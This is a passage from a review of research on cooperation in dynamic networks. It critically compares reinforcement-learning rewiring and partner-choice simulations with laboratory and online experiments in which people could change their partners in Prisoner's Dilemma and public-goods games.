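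*Enhancing cooperation in dynamic networks through reinforcement-learning-based rewiring strategies* (Lee, Chen and Shi, 2025) applies the Bush–Mosteller rule to rewiring, so the rule adjusts a player's probability of cutting a link instead of her probability of cooperating. The largest study of learned rewiring uses this version of the rule as its main comparison.

### Fifty thousand players with separate values for each neighbour

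In *Q-Learning—Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks*, Weng and Lee (2025) placed 50,000 players on a scale-free network with four neighbours per player on average. Two cooperators each get 1, and two defectors each get 0. A defector who meets a cooperator gets $1+D$, and the cooperator gets $-D$. Weng and Lee varied $D$, which measures the strength of the dilemma, from 0 to 0.3. They ran the main simulations for ten million rounds, 30 times per setting.

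A player in this model has two tables of Q-values for each neighbour, one for choosing an action and one for deciding whether to cut the link, so she can treat each neighbour differently. Both tables distinguish three states, according to whether neither, one or both of the two players cooperated in the last round. She updates the action values after every round, but she updates the cutting values only when she gets a chance to rewire, based on her total reward from that neighbour since the last chance. With both tables she discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9, and she chooses at random 2% of the time.

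The model also contains two rules that are fixed rather than learned. Only a player who has just cooperated with a defector may cut the link between them. After cutting it, she searches for other cooperators if more than half her actions are cooperative, and for other defectors otherwise.

The results depended on how often players could rewire:

| Rounds between chances to rewire | Cooperation after ten million rounds |
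|---|---|
| 1 | Above 90% for most values of $D$ up to about 0.18, then a gradual decline |
| 100 | A sharp decline, especially for $D$ above 0.15 |
| 10,000 | A partial recovery when $D$ is low, but little cooperation when it is high |

When players could rewire every round, those with many neighbours came to cooperate fully, and cooperators formed large clusters. When they could rewire only every 100 rounds, cooperation varied widely, and players with few neighbours lost the most. When they could rewire only every 10,000 rounds, cooperation partly recovered among players with many neighbours.

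Weng and Lee conclude that Q-learners judge the long-term value of their relationships and use rewiring to build cooperative networks. But unlike Kianercy and Galstyan's learners, who always learned to defect against the people they met, these learners look ahead and can reward or punish each neighbour separately. Both differences could support cooperation without any rewiring. With a discount factor of 0.9, lasting mutual cooperation is worth $1/(1-0.9)=10$, while a player who defects on a partner who then defects forever gets at most 1.3. Two fixed neighbours could therefore keep each other cooperative if they learned to retaliate. The paper includes no comparison with a network without rewiring, so we can't tell how much of the cooperation would have emerged anyway.

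### Learning when to cut and knowing where to look

Weng and Lee tested the two parts of rewiring separately, with $D$ fixed at 0.18. Players decided whether to cut a link by Q-learning, by the Bush–Mosteller rule, or at random with 10% probability. They then looked for a cooperator, a similar player, or anyone.

| Decision to cut | New partner | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Anyone | Baseline |
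| Random | A cooperator | Almost complete with a chance to rewire every round, then falling to the baseline as chances become rarer |
| Random | A similar player | Highest with a chance every 10 rounds, close to the baseline when chances are rarer |
| Q-learning | Anyone | High, except for a dip with a chance every 100 rounds |
| Bush–Mosteller | Anyone | Moderate, with a dip at intermediate intervals |
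| Q-learning | A cooperator or a similar player | Above 80% at every interval |
| Bush–Mosteller | A cooperator or a similar player | Above the baseline, with a dip around 1,000 rounds |

The second row matters most for the paper's explanation. Players who cut links at random but can recognise cooperators reach almost full cooperation when they can rewire every round. So in the setting with the most cooperation, players don't need to learn when to leave, because the modeller has already told them where to go.

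Such a search could raise cooperation, measured in this study as the share of all actions that are cooperative, even if nobody changes her behaviour. When an exploited cooperator replaces a defector with someone who usually cooperates, a link with one cooperative action may become a link with two. Under the rule that only exploited cooperators may cut links, the new link can then be cut only after an accidental defection. Links in which cooperators are exploited disappear, and cooperative links accumulate.

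Learned cutting also does well without the search, as the fourth row shows. Each component can thus produce high cooperation in some conditions, and learned cutting seems most useful when chances to rewire are rare. But the comparison with random cutting is not entirely fair at long intervals. If these runs lasted the usual 100,000 rounds, players who could rewire every 10,000 rounds had only ten chances. A player who cuts with a probability of 10% would then cut a given link about once per run at most, while a learner could cut it at every chance. A better control would cut at random but as often as the learners do. Still, ten decisions are not much to learn from, so the strong performance of Q-learning at this interval is surprising.

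The comparison with Bush–Mosteller learning has similar problems. The Bush–Mosteller players made a random decision 20% of the time, compared with 2% for the Q-learners. Their aspiration level was 1.1, above the payoff of 1 from a round of mutual cooperation. If players can rewire every round, mutual cooperation therefore never satisfies them. If they add up payoffs over 100 rounds, two rounds of mutual cooperation are enough, provided the partner does not exploit them in the rest. These settings may explain the lower cooperation among these players better than a general weakness of the learning rule does.

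A sample of learned Q-values does not support the explanation either. Weng and Lee present it as representative of cooperative environments, but a player with these values would defect in every state. After mutual cooperation, for example, she values defecting at 0.58 and cooperating at 0.15. If one of the two players had defected, she would keep the link, because she values keeping it at 0.41 and cutting it at 0.38. She prefers cutting only after mutual cooperation, when the rules do not allow it. Players with these values could not maintain cooperation above 90%, so the sample either is unrepresentative or contains an error.

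### Why rewiring less often might hurt, then help

The dip at intermediate intervals is the most unusual result. Weng and Lee found that rare rewiring was sometimes better than moderately frequent rewiring, whereas in the imitation models, faster rewiring helps cooperators and slower rewiring brings the outcome closer to that on a fixed network. They suggest that players with few chances to rewire patiently build good relationships, while players at intermediate intervals can neither escape quickly nor form lasting ties.

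The speed of learning may explain the drop. With the learning rate of 0.1 that Weng and Lee use, a Q-value moves about 65% of the way to a constant target in ten updates. An exploited cooperator who can leave after every round may do so before she learns to defect. If she has to wait up to 100 rounds, she will often have started to defect by then, and a defector is not allowed to cut the link.

Pairs of defectors can get stuck for the same reason. A player who usually defects cooperates by accident about 1% of the time, because half of her random choices are cooperative. In about 2% of rounds, exactly one of the two cooperates and becomes eligible to leave. Over 100,000 rounds, such a pair gets about 2,000 opportunities to separate if players can rewire every round, 20 if they can rewire every 100 rounds, and 0.2 if every 10,000. Over ten million rounds, these numbers are a hundred times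 larger.

At the longest interval, the network is thus close to fixed for most of a run. Cooperation may partly recover there because steady neighbours help these learners, as they helped Ezaki and Masuda's learners when the benefit was high and neighbours were few. Rewiring every 100 rounds could then come too late to protect a cooperator but often enough to disturb established pairs. A run without rewiring would test this. If it produced as much cooperation as rewiring every 10,000 rounds, patience in choosing partners would explain little of the recovery.

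Even the size of the dip is uncertain. For the main simulations, Weng and Lee describe a sharp drop with a chance every 100 rounds, particularly when $D$ exceeds 0.15. But in the component test at $D=0.18$, Q-learners who searched for similar players, as in the main model, stayed above 80% at every interval. Elsewhere they report that final cooperation is high at all intervals for $D$ between 0.12 and 0.17, but then that most groups with a chance every 10,000 rounds remain at low cooperation. Differences in run length may explain some of this, but the statements conflict as written.

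Other rules produce different patterns. With random cutting and a search for cooperators, cooperation fell as chances to rewire became rarer. With a search for similar players, it peaked at ten rounds. In *Reinforcement learning facilitates an optimal interaction intensity for cooperation*, players use Bush–Mosteller learning to adjust how strongly they interact with each neighbour, and a moderate rate of change was best for cooperation. This result does not support a general rule that intermediate speeds are harmful, but it does not directly contradict the dip either, because changing the strength of a tie is different from replacing a neighbour.

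Weng and Lee also contradict themselves on whether the changes between these regimes are phase transitions, which are abrupt changes like water freezing. In the caption to their main chart, they write that there is no evidence of a sharp phase transition, and in the abstract they describe distinct patterns rather than sharp transitions. In the discussion, however, they claim "genuine phase transitions" with universal scaling properties. Evidence for a phase transition would normally include a change that becomes sharper as the population grows, but they report only that cooperation hardly depends on population size above 20,000 players. They also estimate an exponent of about 0.3 for the slow approach to the final state when players can rewire every 100 rounds, but slow convergence alone is not a phase transition, as the groups in Friends II that stayed uneven for thousands of rounds illustrate.

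## Learners that can see a partner's record

Kianercy and Galstyan's learners defected against everyone they met because their learning rule did not connect their current actions with their future partners. A player's actions affect her future partners if players can see how potential partners have behaved and prefer those who cooperated. A player who cooperates then has more meetings later, and these may be worth more to her than the immediate gain from defecting. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* derives conditions for several broadly similar mechanisms and finds that learners can come to cooperate when they value the future over the short-term temptation to defect.

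### How much a good record must help

Suppose that cooperating costs a player 1 and gives her partner 3. Ann plays one game today, and her action goes on her record. Tomorrow somebody chooses her with probability $q_C$ if she cooperated and $q_D$ if she defected. If being chosen is worth $v$ to her, cooperating today pays when

$$(q_C - q_D)\,v > 1$$

If she and tomorrow's partner will both cooperate, $v = 3-1 = 2$, so the gap between the two chances must exceed 1/2. Chances of 0.8 and 0.2 meet this condition, but 0.6 and 0.2 do not. If she discounts tomorrow's payoff by a factor $\gamma$, the gap must exceed $1/(2\gamma)$.

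The value of being chosen, $v$, depends on who chooses, and defectors also prefer partners with good records. If only a share $s$ of the players who choose Ann cooperate with her, then $v = 3s-1$. At $s = 0.8$ the gap must exceed 0.71, and at $s = 2/3$ or less no gap is large enough. If $s$ is below one third, being chosen lowers Ann's payoff on average, and she would be better off with a bad record. The mechanism is therefore hard to start in a group of defectors.

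A smaller gap is enough if a bad record lasts. Suppose Ann's partners always cooperate, and she plays only when somebody chooses her, so her record stays the same until then. She would earn $2q_C$ a day on average by always cooperating and $3q_D$ by always defecting, so cooperating is better if $q_C$ is more than 1.5 times $q_D$. This is true when $q_C = 0.4$ and $q_D = 0.2$, a gap of only 0.2.

### Choosing partners by their last action

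Much of the later work on learned partner choice builds on the simulation in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019). In every round, each of 20 players sees every other player's last action and chooses a partner, who cannot refuse. The two then play a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1. Each player learns whom to choose with one neural network and how to act with another. Choosing a partner earns no reward in itself. The players discount future rewards by a factor of 0.99. They act at random in 5% of games and choose a partner at random 10% of the time.

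Because a player sees only one past action, she has four possible strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit for tat, or the reverse of tit for tat. Tit for tat in this model has the unusual meaning of copying what a partner did in his last game, whoever he played, so a defector can face retaliation from people she has never met.

Over 14 runs, the players typically went through these phases:

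| Episodes | What the players learned |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2,500 | They chose partners poorly and learned to defect |
| 2,500 to 5,000 | They learned to choose recent cooperators, mostly in order to exploit them |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | More of them learned to retaliate, exploitation fell and tit for tat spread |
| 10,000 onwards | Mutual cooperation became the most common outcome, and the group was mostly stable after 15,000 |

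By episode 10,000, about 90% of the chosen partners had cooperated in their last game. With random pairing, the players quickly learned to defect and never stopped.

The payoffs suggest how much of this is due to partner choice and how much to retaliation. Suppose everyone cooperates and visits only recent cooperators. Each player gets 3 from her own visit and, with one visitor on average, another 3 as a host, for a total of 6 a round. A player who always defects gets 4 from exploiting her host but loses her visitors, so she earns less than a cooperator even if nobody retaliates. If her hosts play tit for tat, she gets only 1.

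But while defection is still common, a cooperator attracts many visitors who exploit her, and she gets 0 from each. She benefits from being popular only once she has learned to retaliate or some of her visitors have learned to cooperate. This fits the conclusion of Anastassacos and colleagues that cooperation cannot emerge without tit for tat, although they ran no simulations in which players could not retaliate.

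Tit for tat was the most common strategy in the end but not the most profitable. A player who punishes a defector has a defection on her own record in the next round, so fewer players visit her. Unconditional cooperators benefit from the punishment without losing visitors. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, argue that competition for partners can encourage fair punishment and so help with the problem of who will take on the burden of punishing. That would require records that distinguish punishment from ordinary defection, which a record of a single action cannot do.

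### Leaving without choosing

The assumptions that players can see everyone's last action and visit anyone at will are strong. In *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Leung and Turrini (2024) gave players only the option to leave. Twenty players start in random pairs and play 20 rounds per episode, with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1. Before each round, each player sees her current partner's last action and decides whether to stay. If either leaves, both go into a pool and get new partners at random.

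The players learned to defect within 500 episodes. By episode 3,000, many had learned to stay with a cooperator and leave a defector, a rule known as Out-for-Tat. Others always stayed. Cooperation spread more slowly and overtook mutual defection around episode 20,000. By episode 100,000, nearly 80% of players cooperated, and in longer runs the level settled at about 85%. When players were matched at random instead, defection took over.

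Leung and Turrini think that players learn Out-for-Tat first because it is easier to learn. Players gain immediately by staying with a cooperator and lose little by leaving a defector, while the benefits of tit for tat come later. When Leung and Turrini imposed Out-for-Tat from the start, cooperation grew faster but ended at a similar level, a little over 80%, so having to learn the rule seems mainly to delay cooperation.

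The learning rule printed in the paper does not fully explain this result. After a game, a player updates the value of her action using her payoff and the value of her next situation, which depends only on what her partner has just done. Since the two act at the same time, her own action cannot affect that situation. Under this rule, the value of cooperating would therefore not include the benefit of keeping a partner, and defection would always be valued more highly. The program may instead have counted all later payoffs in the episode, as the model Fan and Turrini built with Leung does.

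The option to leave also has a disadvantage, because a defector can exploit one partner, leave before he retaliates, and exploit the next. In Leung and Turrini's model, new partners can see her record, so one who plays tit for tat will defect against her at once. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues compared the two effects of leaving in simulations of evolving strategies (*Repeated games with partner choice*, 2025). The option to leave weakened discipline within pairs but let players get away from defectors. Average cooperation was substantially higher with the option than without it, partly because similar players ended up together. Reinforcement learners may not need a new partner's record either. Russell and colleagues cite their own *Defection at First Sight* (2026), in which players with no prior information about their opponents learn whom to leave, and cooperation still emerges.

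The threat of leaving deters defectors less as cooperation spreads. Russell and colleagues proved that, under the average equation for their policy-gradient learners, a group can move towards full cooperation but never reach it. If everyone else cooperates, a defector who loses her partner gets another cooperator. Under active choice she would have fewer visitors, however cooperative the group.

Players reached full cooperation in a model by Fan and colleagues, where each player can have many neighbours at once. A player sees a neighbour's last action when she decides whether to cut their link, but when two strangers consider forming a link, each sees only her own last action. Players therefore need records only of their current neighbours.

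Cooperation unexpectedly fell and then recovered as link changes became rarer. All players ended up cooperating when they had at least one chance to change links for every five games. When these chances were between 1% and 6% as frequent as games, only about 40% cooperated, but at 0.1% the level rose again to about 95%. With no link changes at all, it was below 20%. Fan and colleagues attribute the recovery to the small number of neighbours that players had in these runs. Even with such rare changes, players had time over 200,000 episodes to shed most of their initial 99 links, which they could not do in a fixed network. Weng and Lee's Q-learners also cooperated more when rewiring was very rare than when it was moderately rare, but their rewiring replaced links instead of removing them, so the cause may be different.

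*To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty* (Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini, 2024) studies a related model in which players learn when to cut links but choose their actions by imitating each other. In this model, full cooperation required players to stop being loyal to defectors.

Players can also learn to form ties for reasons unrelated to cooperation. In Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), *Social Structure Emergence*, 100 players on a ring repeatedly link to friends of friends and are rewarded for the value of their position in the network. Players who seek closeness to their neighbours form communities, while those who seek to be on the shortest paths between others form a small-world network. A suitable mixture of these aims produces a well-connected core with a periphery. The players do not play a game after they link, so the model cannot show whether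 such ties would encourage cooperation.

### Missing and outdated records

People in real groups seldom know what everyone else did last. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) restricted what players could see in the model of Anastassacos and colleagues. In the strictest version, a player knows only what each of the others last did to her.

| What players know and learn from | Games with mutual cooperation |
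|---|---|
| Their own games only | Below 20% |
| The same, but players also learn whom to choose from the visits they receive | Above 40% |
| The same, plus one random observer of every game | Above 90% |

Players chose only 1.5 different partners per episode on average without observers, compared with about 4.3 with observers. Without observers, they stayed with familiar partners and had little warning when another player became a better choice or a familiar partner changed strategy.

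With one observer per game, most records are still out of date. In a group of 30, a player takes part in about two games a round, so Ann has about a 2 in 28 chance of observing one of Ben's games. If she doesn't play him herself, she sees what he does roughly once every 14 rounds. In a group of 50 the wait is about 24 rounds, and mutual cooperation fell to about 85%. Adding a second observer cut the wait to 12 rounds, and cooperation rose above 90% again. The age of the records could therefore explain most of the effect of group size in this model. Leung and Turrini's players, who always saw their current partner's last action, cooperated about as much in groups of 40 and 60 as in groups of 20.

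Records in the observer model can be missing or old, but they are never false. A player cannot lie about a defection or spread a bad report about a rival. The researchers suggest adding recommendations from third parties as a next step, which would make false reports possible.

### More information can help defectors

Cooperation can take longer to learn when players see more of a partner's record. Son and colleagues let 32 players choose partners based on the partners' last one, five or ten actions. Mutual cooperation took about 100,000 rounds to peak with the longer records, compared with 50,000 when players saw a single action, but its final level did not differ significantly. A single act of cooperation could come from an unconditional cooperator or from a player who retaliates. Over ten actions, the retaliator will probably have defected a few times, so exploiters can avoid her and choose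 an unconditional cooperator instead.

When players also knew whom they were facing, longer records had the opposite effect and raised mutual cooperation from below 30% to above 50%. Son and colleagues attribute this to cooperators having more to learn than defectors. Few players choose a defector, so she only has to learn how to treat the person she visits. A popular cooperator has many visitors and must learn to retaliate against each exploiter separately. A longer record makes it easier for the cooperator to apply one rule to everyone who behaves the same way.

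### Exploration and the size of the neural network

Learners need some random behaviour to discover cooperation, but too much makes records unreliable. In the simulations of Anastassacos and colleagues, a player who had learned to defect still cooperated by accident in one game out of 40, which gave others a first chance to notice and choose a cooperator. The group did not reach cooperation with less exploration, even in twice as many episodes, while more exploration took it through the phases faster but left it less cooperative in the end. By then accidents harmed cooperation, since a cooperator who defected by mistake lost visitors and faced retaliation from players who saw only that action.

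Leung and colleagues found the same trade-off. Mutual cooperation began to grow around episode 12,500 when their players acted at random 1% of the time, and around episode 25,000 when they did so 0.5% of the time. At 5%, it grew sooner but stayed below 80%. More players cooperated unconditionally at that rate, which left the group less able to resist defectors.

Leung and Turrini used Boltzmann choice, under which players explore less as the differences between their learned values grow. They warn that the cooperative pairs might not be stable if players kept exploring at a fixed rate.

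The neural networks also matter. Anastassacos and colleagues tried sizes from 32 to 256 units and reported the results for 256, which were the most consistent. Leung and colleagues chose their learning and exploration rates after trying many combinations. Both studies show that selfish learners can reach cooperation through partner choice, but they give less evidence of how often learners with other settings would do so.

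## Experiments with people and with language models

In a simulation, the researcher chooses how fast the players learn and how much they explore, and the results often depend on those choices. In an experiment with people, the researcher doesn't choose how the players learn, but can still control who meets whom, how often ties may change and what the players see. Experiments can therefore show whether partner choice raises cooperation without first establishing how people learn.

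### People on fixed networks

In most experiments with fixed networks, the network's shape made little difference to cooperation. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) had groups of 24 play a game in which contributions benefited a player's neighbours. Average contributions did not differ significantly across the five networks used, which ranged from separate cliques to a random graph. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed the choices of 400 people who played a Prisoner's Dilemma on a square grid. Players kept their places in 15 groups, and the structure changed after every round in ten. Cooperation was well below what theoretical models had predicted.

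The largest of these experiments put 625 people on a grid and 604 on a network where players had between two and 16 neighbours. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, give the average cooperation rates:

| | Fixed neighbours | Neighbours reshuffled every round |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 37% | 29% |
| Uneven network | 41% | 32% |

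The original experimenters concluded that networks do not promote cooperation, mainly because the two shapes gave such similar results. But cooperation was eight or nine percentage points higher with fixed neighbours than with reshuffled ones, so meeting the same people again may have helped a little.

*Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation* (2014) found that a fixed network clearly helped people cooperate. Cooperation stayed high as long as the ratio of its benefit to its cost was larger than the number of neighbours. Ezaki and Masuda point out that the earlier experiments had used smaller benefits, which could explain why those experiments found no effect. Their simulated learners showed the same pattern.

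### Letting people change partners

Three early experiments compared fixed networks with networks that the players could change. *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation* (Fehl, van der Post and Semmann, 2011) used small groups in a laboratory. *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) and *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating* (Wang, Suri and Watts, 2012) used larger groups recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

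| | Fehl and colleagues | Rand and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group size | 10 | About 20 on average | 24 |
| Length | 30 rounds, unknown to the players | An 80% chance of another round each time | 12 rounds |
| Action | Separate for each partner | The same for all neighbours | The same for all neighbours |
| Changing ties | Players could end ties after each round and got random new partners | 10% or 30% of all pairs came up for review after each round | Players chose whom to drop and whom to approach |
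| New ties need consent | No | No | Yes |

Fehl and colleagues found that players cooperated more when they could end ties, and that they mostly ended ties with defectors. The option to leave raised cooperation even though players chose a separate action for each partner, and so could already punish a defector without hurting anyone else.

In the experiment of Rand and colleagues, a player who cooperated gave up 50 points per neighbour, and each neighbour gained 100. At the start, a fifth of all possible links existed, so a player in a group of 20 had about four neighbours. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) reports that when a pair came up for review, the computer showed one of the two, chosen at random, what the other had just done. That player could then cut the link, or create one if none existed.

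Cooperation remained high only on networks where 30% of pairs came up for review. It declined where 10% did, on fixed networks, and on networks reshuffled every round. Players mostly cut links to defectors and formed links with cooperators. The benefit was twice the cost and players had about four neighbours, so the decline on fixed networks fits the rule from the 2014 experiment.

The reshuffled networks show that change alone is not enough to support cooperation. This control is important because some models predict that changing networks can help cooperation even when nobody chooses the changes. However, it is not perfectly matched to the successful treatment, because it replaced all neighbours every round, while the treatment reviewed fewer than a third of the pairs. Replacing the same number of links at random as in the treatment would isolate the effect of choice better.

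Not every kind of choice helps cooperation. Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015), in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, let people move around a partly empty grid and found no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed, but those at the edge soon stopped tolerating exploitation and the clusters dissolved. Players on a grid choose a location rather than individual partners, so they cannot leave one bad neighbour without leaving all the others.

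### Was cutting ties enough of a threat?

The payoffs in Rand and colleagues' experiment suggest that fear of losing partners was not the only reason to cooperate. Suppose everyone else always cooperates, cuts links to defectors at every opportunity, and never retaliates in any other way. With an 80% chance of another round, a link to one of these players is worth 50/(1 − 0.8) = 250 points in total to someone who always cooperates.

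A player who always defects earns 100 points a round from the same link. When 30% of pairs come up for review, her neighbour has only a 15% chance per round of deciding whether to keep the link. If the neighbour cuts it, the defector can restore it whenever their pair comes up again and the decision is hers. Allowing for this, the link is worth about 360 points to her, or about 430 when 10% of pairs are reviewed.

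More frequent reviews thus made defection less attractive without making it unprofitable. Something else must have kept players cooperating, such as the risk that neighbours would defect in return, a reluctance to exploit people, or an overestimate of how often others would cut them off. *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation* (Melamed, Simpson and Harrell, 2017) classified people as egoistic or prosocial beforehand, then formed networks of only egoists, only prosocial players, or half of each. As the title indicates, prosocial players were important for cooperation.

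According to the Harvard Gazette's *Nice guys can finish first* (2011), players who had not cooperated were about twice as likely to start cooperating after being shunned. A reinforcement learner that responds to its total payoff, which falls when it loses neighbours, might react in the same way. Ezaki and Masuda's learners would not, because they respond to the average payoff per neighbour. But the players were also told how many people had cut links with them, so they may have reacted to that information instead of the loss of points.

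### How often ties need to change

Rand and colleagues' results seem to show a threshold, with no lasting cooperation at 10% and stable cooperation at 30%. Wang and colleagues tested a much wider range, letting players make one, three or five changes after every round, after every third round, or only once in the middle of the game. Every player began with five neighbours, either in cliques of six or in a random graph.

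When players could change ties at least every third round, cooperation stayed between 80% and 100% for most of the game, while it declined on fixed networks. In the last few rounds, it fell as low as on fixed networks. One opportunity every three rounds, or three in the whole game, was enough for a significant increase, and further opportunities helped less and less. With only one opportunity halfway through, the effect was small and often not significant.

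Wang and colleagues attribute the larger effect mainly to their players' freedom to choose whom to approach and whom to leave. In Rand and colleagues' design, a cooperator with a bad neighbour had to wait until that pair came up for review. Requiring consent also matters because it prevents a defector from restoring a tie that a cooperator has just cut.

Changing ties very often can harm cooperation under other rules. Shirado, Fu and colleagues, in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* (2013), ran 90 networks with 1,529 people and found that cooperation was highest when ties changed at an intermediate rate. When ties changed too slowly, people kept many of them, including some to defectors. When ties changed too fast, defectors reattached themselves to cooperators faster than cooperators could drop them.

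This is the opposite of what happened among Weng and Lee's Q-learners and in the model of Fan and colleagues, where cooperation was lowest at intermediate rates. But the simulated players had thousands of rounds or episodes to learn in, and their cooperation dipped when partner changes were rare by the standards of any experiment with people. A game of 12 rounds cannot show what happens if players may change partners only once every hundred rounds.

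### Avoiding defectors or cutting them off

In most rewiring models, cooperators punish defectors by leaving them. Wang and colleagues' players rarely did this, and only 10% of their changes to links were deletions. Cooperators accepted about 40% of the links that defectors proposed to them and seldom cut those links later. Cooperators and defectors still separated to some extent, because cooperators approached other cooperators and defectors made fewer proposals to cooperators than to other defectors.

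The payoffs explain part of this. Two linked cooperators got 4 points each, and two linked defectors got 1 each. When a defector was linked to a cooperator, the defector got 7 and the cooperator lost 1. A cooperator who could make one change gained 4 points a round by adding another cooperator but only 1 by dropping a defector. Defectors earned something from every link, so they had no reason to cut any.

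This explanation works less well for groups that could make three or five changes a round. By the fourth round, almost everyone in these groups was linked to everyone else. There were hardly any links left to add, so cutting a link no longer meant passing up a better move. Yet when a few players started to defect, cooperators tended to defect as well instead of cutting their links to the defectors, and defection spread through the group.

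A cooperator in such a group might have 20 cooperating neighbours and three who defect. Cutting the three links saves her 3 points a round. If she defects instead, she gains 3 points from each cooperator and 2 from each defector, or 66 points in that round. Linking to everybody had made defection very tempting for the players.

Wang and colleagues then changed two payoffs so that a cooperator lost 5 points against a defector and two defectors lost 1 point each. The share of deletions rose to 22%. In seven of the nine groups with changing ties, cooperation was above 90% in nine of the 12 rounds. Players again added links quickly at first, but near the end they removed them as fast as they could.

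Kianercy and Galstyan's equations also depend on whether meeting a defector is better or worse than being alone. In the experiment, two defectors stayed linked under the first set of payoffs, where they do better by meeting, and began to separate under the second, where they do better alone. The equations predict defection in both cases, but the people cooperated at very high rates for most of the game.

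The groups did not split into pairs or stars either. Players in the models choose one partner a round, but people in this experiment could have as many links as they liked, and when most of them cooperated, each additional link usually raised a player's payoff. An experiment that limited the number of links, as Staudigl and Weidenholzer's model does, would have tested the predictions about pairs and stars more directly.

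### Moody conditional cooperation

Many people in these games are conditional cooperators, who cooperate more when their neighbours do. In several experiments, however, players' responses to their neighbours also depended on their own choices in the previous round. People who had just cooperated continued if enough neighbours had cooperated too, while those who had just defected tended to defect again whatever their neighbours did. Researchers call this pattern moody conditional cooperation.

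It looks like a complicated rule, but the Bush–Mosteller rule produces something similar without any reference to what the neighbours did. Take a learner with Ezaki and Masuda's settings (cooperating costs 1 and benefits a neighbour by 6, with an aspiration level of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.2) whose probability of cooperating is 50%. After one round it becomes:

| Neighbours who cooperated | If she cooperated | If she defected |
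|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 60% |
| Half | 60% | 31% |
| All | 83% | 12% |

A learner surrounded by cooperators is satisfied and repeats her last action, whether she cooperated or defected, though she is more satisfied if she defected. She knows only her own action and payoff, but an observer who compared her choices with her neighbours' would think she was responding to them in two different moods.

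*Learning dynamics explains human behaviour in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (Cimini and Sánchez, 2014) compares several ways players might revise their behaviour. Only reinforcement learning led to stable moody cooperation. *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior* (Horita et al., 2017) fits learning models to people's choices in two kinds of social dilemma. These models described the data about as well as a model that assumed moody cooperation directly. Learning is therefore a plausible explanation, but the fits do not show that it is better than a rule of reciprocity.

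A player's response to her payoff is hard to separate from her response to the actions that produced it, because within a single game her own action and the number of neighbours who cooperated determine what she earned. To separate the two, an experiment would have to change the payoffs while keeping the pattern of actions the same.

### Evidence against a simple learning rule

Jordan and colleagues reanalysed the choices in Rand and colleagues' experiment and found that defectors with more cooperative neighbours were more likely to start cooperating, which does not fit the table above. According to their combined estimate, the odds of switching were about three and a half times as high for a defector surrounded by cooperators as for one surrounded by defectors. Under the Bush–Mosteller rule, a higher payoff from defecting always makes a player less likely to switch.

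This is not a conclusive refutation, because the analysis accounted for the round and the number of neighbours but not for how often a player had cooperated earlier. Players with cooperative neighbours may have been more cooperative in general, and so more likely to return to cooperation after a single defection.

Jordan and colleagues also report that three earlier experiments on fixed networks had not found this effect. In those experiments, players could see their neighbours' earnings, and defectors usually earned more. Players in the experiment of Rand and colleagues saw only their neighbours' actions. If seeing earnings made the difference, people were comparing themselves with others, which a player who learns only from her own payoffs would not do.

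Where ties changed fastest, Jordan and colleagues concluded that players were fairly likely to switch to cooperation however their neighbours behaved. They suggest that these players wanted to attract new partners. That would require foresight, which the simple rules do not have. (In their estimates over all rounds, though, cooperative neighbours still made a switch more likely in these networks.)

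Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that players looked ahead. Groups that could change ties cooperated more from the beginning, before any player had gained or lost a partner, and cooperation collapsed shortly before the end. A simple reinforcement learner starts the same way whether or not ties can change, and its choices don't depend on how many rounds are left.

But the same 108 people filled all the places in the 94 games, each playing about 21 games on average. They could have learned from earlier games that cooperating is worthwhile when ties can change and that others defect near the end. A player who learned this way would need to keep separate weights for different conditions and stages of the game. The order of the conditions was random, and the statistical analysis allowed for experience, but neither step would remove what players had learned about each condition.

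### How people learn about ties

Almost all the fits concern actions. Ezaki and Masuda suggest that reinforcement learning might also account for cooperation when people can change ties, but their simulations do not include such changes.

The experiments offer some evidence of how people choose partners. In Rand and colleagues' experiment, players decided whether to link to people they had never met based on those people's last action. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, players could see up to five past actions of everyone in the group, and cooperators preferred to approach other cooperators. A tie weight that changes only after a meeting cannot explain either choice, because a player would have the same weight for every stranger. In this respect, the participants were more like the simulated learners who can see a partner's record.

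Cooperators' reluctance to cut links to defectors is also hard to explain as learning from payoffs. They lost a point a round on each of these links and would have got zero without it, so a learner who compared the two should gradually have dropped the link. Twelve rounds may have been too few for such a small loss to matter. When the loss rose to 5 points, players cut more links, as one would expect if payoffs influence ties.

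Researchers disagree about the role of reputation. *Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups* (2015) argues that players cooperate on changing networks mainly because they can see each other's past actions. Ties between cooperators lasted longer when players could see longer records of those actions.

*Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* (2018) reported an experiment with 2,675 people that separately varied whether network ties could change and how much information players received about reputations. Players used reputations to choose partners, but of these two factors, only whether ties could change affected the level of cooperation. Clustering in the initial network affected cooperation only when ties were fixed.

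In *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation* (Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2016), 156 people played repeated two-person games in groups of six, without choosing their partners. Telling players the outcome of every game in their group, instead of only their own, did not raise cooperation.

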